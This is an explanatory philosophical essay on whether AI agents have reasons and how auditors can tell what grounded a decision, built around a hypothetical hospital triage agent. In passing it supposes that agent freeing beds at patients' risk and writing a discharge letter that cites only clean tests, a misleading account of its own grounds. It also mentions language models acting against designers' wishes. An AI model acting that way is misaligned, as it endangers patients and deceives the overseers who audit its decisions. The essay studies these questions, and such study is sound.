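In the triage example, reading every heart tracing might keep other patients waiting. If the delay did more harm than the reading prevented, the best program might leave some tracings unread and occasionally send home somebody with a 20% risk. That defence is easy to abuse, since a hospital could excuse almost any lapse as necessary for speed. Russell and Subramanian can prove that their mail sorter has the best program available, but nobody can prove this for a triage agent. A hospital can only show that the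 alternatives it tried did worse.

Bounded optimality also does not determine the grounds for a particular decision. B alone and A followed by B are equally good programs, but they may use different rules to route the same letter. The best program also need not be one that people can follow. Russell and Subramanian share Daniel Dennett's conclusion, from his discussion of how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students, that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

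### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Another tradition builds agents that store the grounds for their decisions. It began with the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that beliefs and desires are not enough to explain how people with limited time get things done. He argued that people also need intentions, which are commitments to act. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of somebody who plans to cook pasta for the family on Saturday. This intention creates pressure to find the means, so the cook forms an intention to go to the grocery store. The first intention also narrows the options, so the cook does not consider visiting a music shop instead.

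Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this theory into a design for software in 1988, and others developed it into a family of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out to connect the theory of such agents with working implementations. Details differ between systems, but a BDI triage agent would repeat roughly this cycle:

1. It takes in new events and updates its beliefs. The laboratory reports a second clean blood test, and the agent stores that fact.
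2. It searches its library of plans for those that fit its beliefs, and filters out any that conflict with its existing intentions.
3. It deliberates, comparing the remaining options in the light of its beliefs and desires.
4. It adopts the winning plan as an intention.
5. It works out the means. A discharge requires a letter, a prescription and a way home.
6. It carries out the next step, drops any intention that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil, and starts again.

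The careful agent and the bed-target agent produce the same discharge letter, but if they keep logs, an auditor can read the ground of each discharge there. The careful agent's log shows that the second clean test triggered a plan for low-risk chest pain, which required a normal tracing and two normal blood tests and served the goal of treating patients safely. In the bed-target agent's log, the trigger is that free beds have fallen below target, and the goal is to free a bed.

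A BDI agent stores both parts of a reason in Davidson's sense, the attitude and the belief, and its log records which pair led to the action. Whether such stored items are really reasons is disputed. The log would also expose the software fault that filed a discharge order whenever a clean result came in, because no intention would have led to that order.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 formal definition of intention offers a further check. In their logic, an agent committed to a goal keeps it until it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be. The commitment can also depend on another condition, often the reason for having the goal, and the agent may drop the goal once it stops believing that the condition holds. If the agent's plan to discharge the man depends on his being at low risk, an abnormal blood test will make the agent drop it. If the plan depends on the bed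 shortage, the test will make no difference, but the opening of a new ward will make the agent drop it. An auditor can therefore learn the ground of the decision by asking what would have made the agent drop its plan.

Intentions also complicate the search, because a decision may rest on outdated beliefs. Suppose the agent decides at six o'clock to discharge the man, and at seven he starts to sweat. Keeping him would conflict with that intention, so the agent filters the option out and never compares it with sending him home. Bratman, Israel and Pollack included an override that can put an excluded option back into deliberation, but they did not specify when it should. Cariani explains that the override has to take less work than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate afresh every time. It will also make mistakes, because an override that always predicted the result of deliberation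 would make deliberation unnecessary.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an excluded option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. The triage agent might watch one vital sign and reopen the case if that sign crossed a threshold. An auditor would then have to examine both the beliefs and goals from which the agent formed its intention at six and the threshold that did not trigger a review at seven. The fault could lie in the threshold even if all the stored reasons for the discharge were good.

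An agent's grounds for a decision can be judged only if it keeps a record of them. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, says that an agent should store the alternatives it considered and why it preferred one of them, and be able to retrieve this when somebody asks. Some earlier agents for military missions recorded their decisions and linked their actions to objectives, but could not explain why they had preferred one activity to another. Langley also rejects plausible rationalisations that an agent composes after the event. The agent should be able to report what led to its choice, and opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice" for this.

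### Reasons as rules that can lose

A BDI log records what the agent was trying to achieve, but both freeing a bed and protecting a patient can appear in it as goals. Some researchers want agents to store normative reasons as well.

The usual alternative is to train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that a reward is a poor substitute for a reason. There are usually several reasons, of different kinds, for and against an action. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant now and bad for one's health later, but the agent receives one number for it. If the triage agent gains 5 points for freeing a bed and loses 20 for endangering the patient, it learns only that the discharge was worth −15. The only justification such an agent can give for an action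 is that it maximized the reward.

Most of the alternatives build on John Horty's default logic. In it, a reason theory consists of a set of facts, a set of default rules that link facts to the actions they favour, and a priority ordering among the rules. A rule is triggered when its premise is true. It is defeated if a stronger triggered rule favours something incompatible. The agent ought to do what the triggered and undefeated rules support.

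Suppose the triage agent has two rules:

- **Bed rule:** if the department is short of beds, discharge the patient.
- **Tracing rule:** if the heart tracing is abnormal, keep the patient in.

Whoever installed the two rules gave the bed rule priority over the tracing rule. On a crowded evening, a woman arrives with an abnormal tracing. Both rules are triggered, the bed rule defeats the tracing rule, and the agent sends her home. A doctor who reviews the case says the agent should have kept her in because her tracing was abnormal. The agent already has a rule for keeping in patients with abnormal tracings, so its mistake must be in the ordering, and it moves the tracing rule above the bed rule.

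| Patient | Rules triggered | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal tracing, beds short | Both | Discharge | Keep in |
| Abnormal tracing, beds free | Tracing rule | Keep in | Keep in |
| Clean tests, beds short | Bed rule | Discharge | Discharge |
| Clean tests, beds free | Neither | No guidance | No guidance |

The correction has fixed the woman's case. But when the man with clean tests arrives on a crowded evening, the agent still discharges him because of the bed shortage, not his tests. The doctor won't object, since the man ought to go home. The agent will keep using the bed rule until it discharges someone with an abnormal blood test and a normal tracing. An auditor could foresee this mistake by reading the rules instead of waiting for a bad decision.

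Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype that learns its reasons from corrections like the doctor's. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It can knock people off the bridge, and people sometimes fall into the river and drown unless it rescues them. At first the robot may have no rule that treats a person in the water as a reason to act, so it continues its delivery. It then gets feedback from a "moral judge", simulated by a program, that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a default rule linking the danger to that obligation. From the same kind of feedback, it can learn which obligation takes priority when it can't reach a drowning person without pushing someone else off the bridge. Separate components turn the obligations into behaviour. One can block any movement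 that would push a person off, and another is a neural network trained to carry out rescues. In initial tests, the robot learned its obligations from the feedback and acted on them, although the experiments also exposed limitations in the design.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend the idea to agents of almost any design, including language models. They object to "flattening" an agent's practical goals and moral constraints into one learned policy, where nobody can inspect or dispute them separately. GRACE divides the work among three modules. A moral module applies default rules to the situation and lists the kinds of action that are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action to further its goals. A guard then blocks the action if it isn't of a permitted kind.

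One example is an AI therapist with one rule for protecting sensitive data and a stronger one for following the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the therapist keeps it private and does nothing. A human adviser then identifies the wrong action, the kind of action that was expected, and the reason for it, which is that the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds a rule for reporting foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule. If the therapist now decides to phone for help, the guard can block a call to a non-emergency number.

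Knoks and Slavkovik write that their field has largely neglected the theory of reasons. They count such work and Faroldi's "Reasons-based artificial agents" (2026) among the few exceptions.

### Where explicit rules fall short

A store of rules makes part of the grounds for an agent's decisions easy to assess. A hospital that found the bed rule could ask who wrote it and could delete it, but it could do neither with a preference spread over a neural network's weights. How much this helps depends on where the rules come from and whether they control the agent's behaviour.

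In GRACE the adviser might be a user, a committee of experts or a set of principles drawn up through public deliberation, and Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the rules will be only as good as the adviser's feedback. The adviser comments only when the agent has done something impermissible, so the bed rule could go uncorrected as long as the discharges were correct.

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe an eldercare robot that chooses actions using a principle learned from ethicists' judgements. The ethicists compare pairs of actions, agree on how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as minimising harm and respecting autonomy, and say which action is preferable. A learning program then finds a principle that fits all their judgements. The robot scores its six possible actions on seven duties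 and uses the principle to rank them. The original version could not explain its choices, so Liao and colleagues wrote out its implicit knowledge as formal arguments. These can show why the robot reminded a patient to take a medicine instead of charging its battery, and an auditor can trace the principle back to the cases the ethicists judged. If the ethicists were wrong about those cases, the robot's grounds will be bad even though its reasoning is clear.

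More generally, a rule can explain why an action was right without explaining why the fact it mentions is a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik describe this division of labour. Pointing to the abnormal tracing answers "Why was it right to keep her in?" But answering "Why is an abnormal tracing a reason to keep her in?" requires a substantive theory, in this case about heart disease and the value of her life, which the default rule does not contain.

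They also criticise systems that rank values in one fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than a child's welfare. The priorities among GRACE's general rules face a similar objection. After a train crash, the bed shortage might be a good reason to send home a patient with a slightly abnormal tracing. The hospital could add a rule for major accidents, but it would have to anticipate the need or wait for a correction. Default rules also handle risk crudely, since the tracing rule treats a 6% chance of a heart attack like a 60% chance. Dargasz discusses the neglect of probabilities as a possible weakness of the approach.

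Developers can sometimes prove that an agent obeys its rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes ETHAN, a BDI agent for unmanned aircraft. A separate planner proposes manoeuvres and labels each one with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people". The agent then ranks the manoeuvres by an ethical policy. Its developers used model checking, which systematically explores the states a program can reach, to verify that the agent violated a principle only when every other option was worse.

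The proof takes the planner's labels as given. According to Dennis and Fisher, this is common, and the published case studies either use very simple methods to turn sensor data into logical facts or have the facts supplied in the right form. An early "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons was designed on the explicit assumption that the system could identify its targets accurately. In the triage agent, a neural network might decide whether a tracing counts as abnormal. If the network has learned to classify tracings by which ward's machine recorded them, the agent will follow its rule perfectly and log an abnormal tracing as its reason for keeping the patient in, even though the decision depended on the machine.

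In GRACE, the reason an action is permissible can also differ from the reason the agent chooses it. Suppose the hospital replaces the bed rule with one that permits a discharge when all the tests are clean. The moral module approves the man's discharge because of his tests. The learned module, which still favors free beds, selects the discharge because it would free one, and the guard lets the order through. The new rule still protects other patients, since the system would block a discharge after an abnormal test. But the record gives the auditor only the reason the discharge was allowed, which may have played no part in the agent's choice.

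The learned module has even more freedom when two rules conflict and neither has priority. If the patient in the therapy example adds that he doesn't want anybody to intervene, the rule for following his wishes conflicts with the rule for reporting harm, and nobody has ranked them. GRACE treats both courses as permissible and leaves the learned module to choose between them, so the explicit record contains no reason for the most difficult choice in the case. Two proof-of-concept versions of GRACE exist, but Jahn and colleagues have not yet evaluated how reliably a full system follows its rules or how good its justifications are.

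### Language models

A language model on its own has no list of beliefs, library of plans or ordering of default rules for an auditor to inspect. The auditor can still apply the outside standards, for example by giving the model thousands of charts and scoring its choices by a performance measure, as Russell and Norvig's definition suggests. Bounded optimality also applies in principle, but nobody can search through every program that the same hardware could run, so a hospital would have to settle for comparing the models available at a given cost and speed.

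Developers often give a language model text that looks like a BDI agent's memory, including instructions, a list of goals and notes from earlier tasks. But a plan in a BDI program cannot run unless its conditions match the agent's stored beliefs, whereas a note may or may not affect a language model's decision. In Nakayashiki's experiments, misleading lessons from unlucky failures influenced only some of the models' choices, so an auditor who found such a lesson in an agent's memory could not conclude that the agent's decision was based on it.

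A developer can also put a language model inside GRACE, as in the therapy example. The reasons for permitting or forbidding an action are then explicit, but the model's choice among the permitted actions is as opaque as before.

*Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current language models arguably respond to reasons to some degree, even without a formal store of them. A model can't handle demanding conversations unless it keeps track of what people want, and if it can respond to their reasons, it might be able to respond to its own. This standard is weak, since an agent can meet it without always choosing the best action. A triage model might meet it by usually keeping patients in when their test results are abnormal and sending them home when the results are normal. That would be good evidence that test results generally affect its decisions, but it might still have discharged the man with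 chest pain on a crowded evening to free his bed.

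## Whether a machine can have reasons of its own

A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but we don't usually think of smoke as its reason for ringing. A triage agent that keeps patients with abnormal tests and discharges those with clean ones might respond to test results in the same way. If so, an auditor who asks whether it discharged the man because of his tests or because of the bed target can only be asking which caused the discharge. If the agent is more like a nurse, the auditor can also ask what it counted in favour of discharging him, and can criticise it for counting the wrong thing.

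Most of the arguments on both sides concern classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as prisoners who are likely to reoffend and those who are not. Some of these arguments do not hold for newer agents, which write plans and act on them.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His favourite example is a chess computer. One could predict its next move by calculating the flow of electrons through it (the physical stance) or by working through its code (the design stance), but either would take enormous effort. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, rank the 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to most stupid, and expect one of the top four. Dennett calls anything that people can usefully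 predict this way an intentional system.

Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, takes this stance towards neural networks that make official decisions, such as one that scores prisoners up for parole using 80 facts about each. The network "believes" those facts, much as the chess computer believes that its king is in check. It also "believes" the generalisations it picked up in training. One might be that offenders over 21 are high-risk if their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. Someone who knew a few such beliefs could predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 would be scored low-risk. A few beliefs can be enough to predict a real system's scores too. Dressel and Farid predicted the scores of an American risk tool with 137 variables from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

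Zerilli thinks the word "belief" is more than a metaphor when applied to the network, but does not claim that the network literally has beliefs. Something plays the same role in interpreting the network as a belief does in interpreting a person, and that is often enough to judge a decision. If the tool treats a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, the prisoner can challenge the score without knowing anything more about the network.

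The argument also rests on a comparison with people, who cannot trace their decisions through the brain and are not expected to. A town council that bans tall buildings explains that it wants to protect the local recreation grounds and believes the ban is necessary. Zerilli argues that if this kind of explanation is good enough for human officials, it should normally be good enough for machines that take their place. The explanation has to be short enough for the affected person to understand and has to predict the system's decisions, including those about new cases, much better than chance.

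Requiring an explanation to predict what a machine does rules out some false explanations. "It wants patients to be safe" predicts what the bed-target agent does on quiet evenings, but not what it does with an abnormal blood test on a crowded evening. Zerilli still accepts some explanations that name the wrong feature. Suppose a network relies on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, and the explanation cites race. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but valuable as long as it predicts the scores. The error is more serious for anyone trying to establish the ground of the decision, because a prisoner's legal complaint may depend on which feature the network used.

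Goals are harder to attribute than beliefs. A parole officer might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release, and the officer's decisions will be baffling until this is discovered. Zerilli assumes that machine learning systems have no such ulterior motives, so the network's only goal is to act on what it believes about reoffending. But Zerilli admits that this goal is close to trivial, since it amounts to little more than doing what the network already does. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers cannot rule out certain absurd hypotheses by watching behaviour, including this one.

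### The manager who has to answer for a decision

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) says that Baum and colleagues and Zerilli defend the idea that researchers can explain a model's output by its reasons. Their argument begins with a person who has to take responsibility for the result.

Herbert, a human resources manager, is using an AI system that ranks applicants to help fill an important post. He has already read the top ten applications and put April, a Black woman, among his best three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three without explanation. Its ranking may reflect bias against Black women, or it may reflect evidence, which Herbert doesn't have, that people with exactly her combination of strengths tend to leave quickly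 for better jobs.

Herbert cannot tell which of these is true, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he overrules the system or follows it. If he follows it and it is biased, he will discriminate against April without being in a position to know it. Many philosophers hold that people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. On that view, Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, and April may have nobody to hold to account. The company gave a human the final decision, but this achieves little when the human and the machine disagree, which is when the machine's advice could have been useful.

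Several kinds of explanation would help Herbert, but the argument is that a reason explanation, which gives the considerations the decider acted on, would help him most. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the system reports that it would have recommended April without the bribe. The system might have disregarded her Yale degree because of the bribe, or it might have counted the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert might accept one of these judgements and reject the other. To compare the system's assessment with his own, he needs to know what part each fact played and how much weight it had.

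This shows why Herbert needs the system's reasons, but not that the system has any. Defenders of the argument define a system's motivating reason as information that plays a certain role in determining its output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. If the system does no reasoning that people could recover, the defenders suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar applicants and taking the reasons from that model.

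The fallback weakens the case because Herbert would be comparing his reasons with those of a substitute. If the substitute rejected April for her work history while the original rejected her for her race, he might follow the original's decision with a clear conscience.

### Reasons and success

Some of the same philosophers, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, later argued in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the fact that people use AI systems because the systems work so well for them.

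A machine's success might support the conclusion that it can have reasons of its own. A good hiring system finds good candidates consistently, not by luck, and it would be odd if this had nothing to do with the facts that make them good candidates. Its recommendations follow the normative reasons for hiring people, so one may want to say that it recommends them for those reasons.

But a system can also succeed by relying on a proxy. Zerilli describes an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. It would do well on similar photographs, but snow is no reason to think that an animal is a wolf rather than a husky. The bed-target agent also does well for as long as the patients it sends home are healthy. Success is evidence that a system has the right reasons only to the extent that no proxy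 could explain it. A proxy is less likely to explain continued success in unfamiliar and varied situations, so the argument is stronger for a versatile agent than for a classifier with one narrow task.

### Graff's argument by cases

Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of opaque systems. Graff divides theories of motivating reasons into two families and argues that, under either one, these methods cannot reveal a model's reasons.

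In one family of theories, the causal and dispositional ones such as Davidson's, a reason is or involves a state that produces the action or disposes the agent to act. The state must also involve a normative attitude, meaning that the agent takes the consideration to favour the action. Something inside the wolf classifier responds to snow and raises the score for "wolf", but Graff objects that it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.

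A defender of the undemanding definition could reply that taking something to favour an action just means giving it the right role in a decision. But in people, that role includes much more than pushing the decision one way. A doctor who relies on a blood test will stop relying on it when told that the laboratory swapped the samples, and will object if a colleague ignores a similar result. Snow keeps pushing the trained classifier towards "wolf" whatever anyone tells it. So one can accept that reasons are a matter of function and still agree with Graff that the classifier has none.

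Interpretive theories, the other family, are closer to Anscombe's view. They require a reason explanation to show what seemed good about the decision to the decider. According to Graff, whoever offers the explanation must therefore be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decider thought the action was a good idea. The decider must also have recognisable concerns and beliefs. A doctor who sends the man home because his tests are clean can add that clean tests make a heart attack unlikely, that hospital stays have risks of their own, and that the man would rather be with his family. If someone asks why snow favours "wolf", the only answer is that the training photographs had snow in them. This explains what the classifier does but does not show that it saw anything good about doing it.

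Zerilli and Graff both interpret the system from outside, but they disagree about how much an interpretation has to provide. Zerilli requires it to be brief and predictive, while Graff requires it to show what point the decider had in making the decision. Graff's view is stronger on the question of reasons, because a network whose only goal is to assign scores has no concern that could make a low score attractive to it. Much of Zerilli's practical advice still holds, because Zerilli allows that an explanation can be just as useful without mentioning beliefs or goals if it is equally brief and predictive.

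Graff prefers to call the results of explainable AI "causal explanations", and warns that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead users to rely on the systems too much. If Herbert hears that the system's reason for rejecting April was that she might soon leave, he may assume, as he could rightly assume of a colleague, that it would reconsider if she promised to stay for ten years.

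### Reasons by proxy

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people affected by automated decisions sometimes need reasons, but doubts that they can get them. A bank rejects a mortgage application and tells the applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. She may still want to know why loan history matters. The bank might use it as a sign of responsible borrowing, or because people with long loan histories tend to be rich, which seems less fair. The same fact made the difference in either case, so she needs the bank's reason for using it.

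Taylor argues that asking for the reason behind a decision treats its source as a rational being like oneself. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car, or asking a cloud why it rained. Like the tree and the cloud, such systems lack the sentience or rationality that usually makes it appropriate to ask for reasons.

A good lending system's decisions vary with the facts that bear on whether to lend, whereas a cloud does not rain more on dry fields because they are dry. This difference makes the comparison less damaging than it looks. Schmidt and colleagues and their opponents disagree about whether varying with the relevant facts amounts to rationality, and the cloud example does not settle that.

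Taylor allows that a system may have reasons by proxy, meaning the reasons of the organisation that uses it. This fits the bed target well. Managers chose it, perhaps because ambulances were queuing outside, and somebody can ask them to defend it. The idea does not fit the wolf classifier, because no engineer had a reason for wanting it to look for snow. A system that learns from data can come to rely on features that nobody chose, and no human reasons then lie behind its use of them. Even where human reasons exist, Taylor points out, the organisation may keep them secret.

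Taylor therefore recommends evaluating automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich or produce racist sentencing, without waiting for evidence of a bad motive. Luck has little effect on a pattern across thousands of applicants, so this avoids the mistake of judging a single decision by how it turned out. The method would expose a bank that systematically turns down the poor, but it would identify the bed-target agent only after that agent had sent home enough sick people to form a pattern. Taylor also concedes that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve the purposes for which people wanted explanations.

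### Reasons that bind the speaker

Zerilli sees no basis to think that a classifier's "reasons" are less faithful to its behaviour than people's stated reasons are to theirs. Psychological evidence seems to support this comparison by casting doubt on people's stated reasons. In one series of experiments, Johansson and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most participants didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

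In follow-up experiments, when participants had to choose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the one they had invented reasons for choosing. Strandberg and colleagues misled people in the same way about their ratings of a policy statement. People's attitudes changed as a result, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had argued for the view they mistakenly thought was theirs.

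Philosophers who study "mindshaping" explain this by saying that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, then hires somebody with even less the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than just conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. She knows this, so she has a motive to make her later decisions fit what she said. Even if her explanation was false when she gave it, it can become a reliable guide to what she does next.

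The explanation tools used with classifiers have no such effect. Suppose a risk-scoring network relies on ethnicity, but a separate program reports that it relies on age, because the two are correlated. The network will go on using ethnicity, and the report will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. Someone who hears a reason from such a program may wrongly assume that, as with the recruiter, it indicates how the system will try to behave in future. People do break their commitments, so this objection implies only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent because people commit to the reasons they give.

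But the human tendency can mislead an auditor who is investigating one past decision. If the recruiter really rejected the first applicant because of his accent, and then applied a strict rule about experience to everybody else, her later record would support a false account of why she rejected him.

### A shared form of life

In the doctoral dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff raises a more general objection. Graff argues that none of the main accounts of reasons gives a convincing answer to whether AI systems can have moral reasons, and suggests a better one based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy.

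Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 but, after reaching 1,000, writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil insists that this is going on in the same way. The examples the pupil has seen do not refute this, because they fit more than one rule. Most people still continue the series the same way as each other. They share the reactions, training and practices that Wittgenstein called a form of life.

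*Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) argues that machines learning moral behaviour from examples may generalise wrongly because they do not share the form of life that lets people learn from such examples properly. A triage agent might watch doctors free beds on crowded evenings by sending home the healthiest patients. It might learn only that one should free beds, whereas a medical student would understand that the doctors were making room for the sick without endangering anyone.

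According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, Graff argues that humans can make moral choices because they belong to a moral community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible. AI systems do not fully belong to this community. Graff concludes that no current system has moral reasons and that none is likely to have them in the foreseeable future.

The claim about learning can be partly tested. If a system generalised from moral examples as people do, even in strange new cases, it would be hard to argue that doing so requires a human form of life. Such a test would not settle the claim about membership, because a system could notice everything a good doctor would without anyone holding it responsible. Graff partly separates the two questions by calling systems "functionally moral" if they respond to the morally important features of a situation without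 having moral reasons. He expects such systems to be feasible only in limited domains, and has developed a version of Horty's default logic for them. His version assigns numbers to facts and rules so that several weak reasons can add up, and a program could learn the numbers from examples.

The form-of-life argument is also about moral reasons, and meeting a bed target is not a moral reason. Even if no machine can discharge a patient out of concern for him, a machine might still be able to discharge him to meet a target. An auditor will need Graff's other argument to rule that out.

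### From classifiers to agents that write plans

Zerilli's argument is explicitly about supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict the labels people have given to examples. An agent built on a language model can receive a goal in words, write a plan, carry it out and revise it when someone objects, which affects both sides of the dispute.

Zerilli could assume good faith because classifiers are too simple to have deceptive motives, but that assumption is no longer safe. *Against Coercion* discusses behaviour by language models that violates their designers' explicit wishes and calls it rational from the models' own perspective. Even if that description is wrong, a triage agent instructed to free beds can write a discharge letter that mentions only the normal test results. An auditor who took the letter as a summary of the agent's beliefs and goals would predict its next decision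 wrongly.

Language models also give the defenders of reasons a reply to Graff, who objected that nobody could answer further "why" questions on the wolf classifier's behalf. A language model can answer such questions at length, explaining what a blood test shows, why a heart attack matters and why it is worth keeping beds free. It can also say that it would change its decision if the laboratory had swapped the samples. This does not meet Graff's demand that the answers be accurate. A model trained on thousands of medical explanations could produce a good one for a decision it made on other grounds. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence, and a later section examines experiments that test them.

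The contrast with the recruiter also changes for a language-model agent. A classifier's explanation comes from a separate program, but an agent often reads its own earlier plans and explanations before its next step, so what it wrote can influence what it does. The misleading lessons in Nakayashiki's experiments had some influence of this kind, but not nearly enough to produce the consistency that people expect of the recruiter. An agent also has no reputation to protect in its next session unless somebody has kept a record for it to read.

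*Against Coercion* points out another way language models differ from people and animals. Animals could start actions long before they could reason, so in nature everything that plans can also act. A language model can analyse a problem deeply in text without doing anything about it. Researchers also describe a "knowing-doing gap" between what a model can work out and what it does. An impressive discussion of a patient's chest pain therefore doesn't show that the considerations in it guided the decision to discharge the patient.

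### Do language models have beliefs and goals?

Some philosophers have changed their minds about whether a machine can have reasons of its own as AI systems have changed. In 2021, Cappelen and Dever described AI as "presumably lacking mental states" and wondered how it could take part in giving and asking for reasons. By 2025 they argued that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) report this later argument in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, but prefer to check whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind.

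Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for inner representations quite strong. In one experiment they rely on, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5, D6, C3. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that such inner states affect what language models produce, and conclude that the models represent the world, which a causal theorist would count as part of having a belief.

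To have a reason for a move, an agent needs a goal as well as a belief about the board. Goldstein and Levinstein think the main open question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. The model's behaviour in games suggests that the outputs might be stable enough, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not regard this evidence as decisive. If a triage model protects patients when the request is worded one way and frees beds when it is worded another, it may have an accurate picture of the ward but no settled aim.

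*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a weaker starting point. It argues that people's ordinary habit of describing language models as knowing, believing and wanting things gives those descriptions some support, though further evidence can overturn it. This applies only to states that can be understood in undemanding terms, and conscious experience calls for more caution. The position suits a hospital, which can investigate what its agent was aiming at without deciding whether the agent feels anything.

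Even a reader who accepts this has to decide which beliefs and goals to attribute to the model. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if a person wrote what a language model writes, we would assume that the person wanted to give a cooperative answer and believed that the words expressed one. He then asks whether the same is true of the model, and exactly which actions it is performing. When the triage model writes that it discharged the man because his tests were clean, it may be reporting its ground or producing the kind of answer that people accept from a doctor, and we would expect the same sentence either way.

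Keshet (2026), by contrast, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that reasons do not guide a language model's outputs. In Keshet's view, a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs, learned from data, fully describes how the model works, and adding randomness to word selection does not make it a chooser. Keshet also holds that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments, attributes its actions to itself, and has thoughts that are about things in their own right, whereas a language model's outputs are about things only derivatively.

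The point about mappings proves little on its own. A complete physical description of a nurse's brain would not mention reasons either, but that would not show that she had none. So Keshet's case depends on the claim that meaning is intrinsic to the nurse's thoughts but only derivative in the model's words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, supports a related claim in response to Grindrod, who proposes that a model's words have meaning because the model produces them by exploiting a link between its inner states and the world. The overview argues that even if Grindrod is right, the words could mean something without the model meaning anything by them, and that there is no strong evidence that the model does mean anything by them.

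Keshet's standard is reasonable for judging responsibility, since it is hard to see what it would mean to hold a language model to a commitment. But it is stricter than an auditor needs for finding the ground of a decision. The hospital wants to know which consideration the agent relied on, whether the agent would rely on it again, and whether the agent would give it up on learning that it was mistaken. An agent could rely on a consideration in this way without being a proper target of blame.

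### What would count as evidence

The views differ in what they would accept as evidence that the triage agent sent the man home because his tests were clean.

| View of reasons | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| Intentional stance | "It wants patients to be safe and believes clean tests mean low risk" predicts its decisions about new patients, on crowded evenings too |
| Undemanding functional definition | The test results helped to determine the discharge, and counted in its favour |
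| Causal theory with a normative attitude | It also stops relying on the tests on learning that the samples were swapped, and faults another agent for ignoring them |
| Interpretive theory | It has recognisable concerns, and someone can accurately say what made the discharge seem worthwhile in the light of them |
| Mindshaping | After giving the tests as its reason, it sticks to them when the bed target pulls the other way |
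| Shared form of life | It takes part in a community whose members teach each other and hold each other responsible |

Most of this evidence is about behaviour, and an investigator could collect much of it by giving the agent invented patients. *Motivation in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment that such a study could follow. Researchers asked five language models about their motivation for various tasks, and also had them choose between pairs of tasks, to compare their reports with their choices. A hospital could ask its agent how much the bed target matters to it, and then see how often the target changes its decisions.

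Philosophers disagree about how much an investigator would learn by looking inside the agent. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on probes and similar methods. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for matching inner states to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to rely on, and would base claims about these attitudes on behaviour. A probe might find "blood test clean" represented in the triage model every evening, including evenings when it discharged patients to free their beds. That would show that the model had the information, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the discharges depended on it.

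Evidence about agents' inner workings matters most when two agents would behave alike in every case, because a causal theorist could still hold that they act for different reasons, while Zerilli could not.

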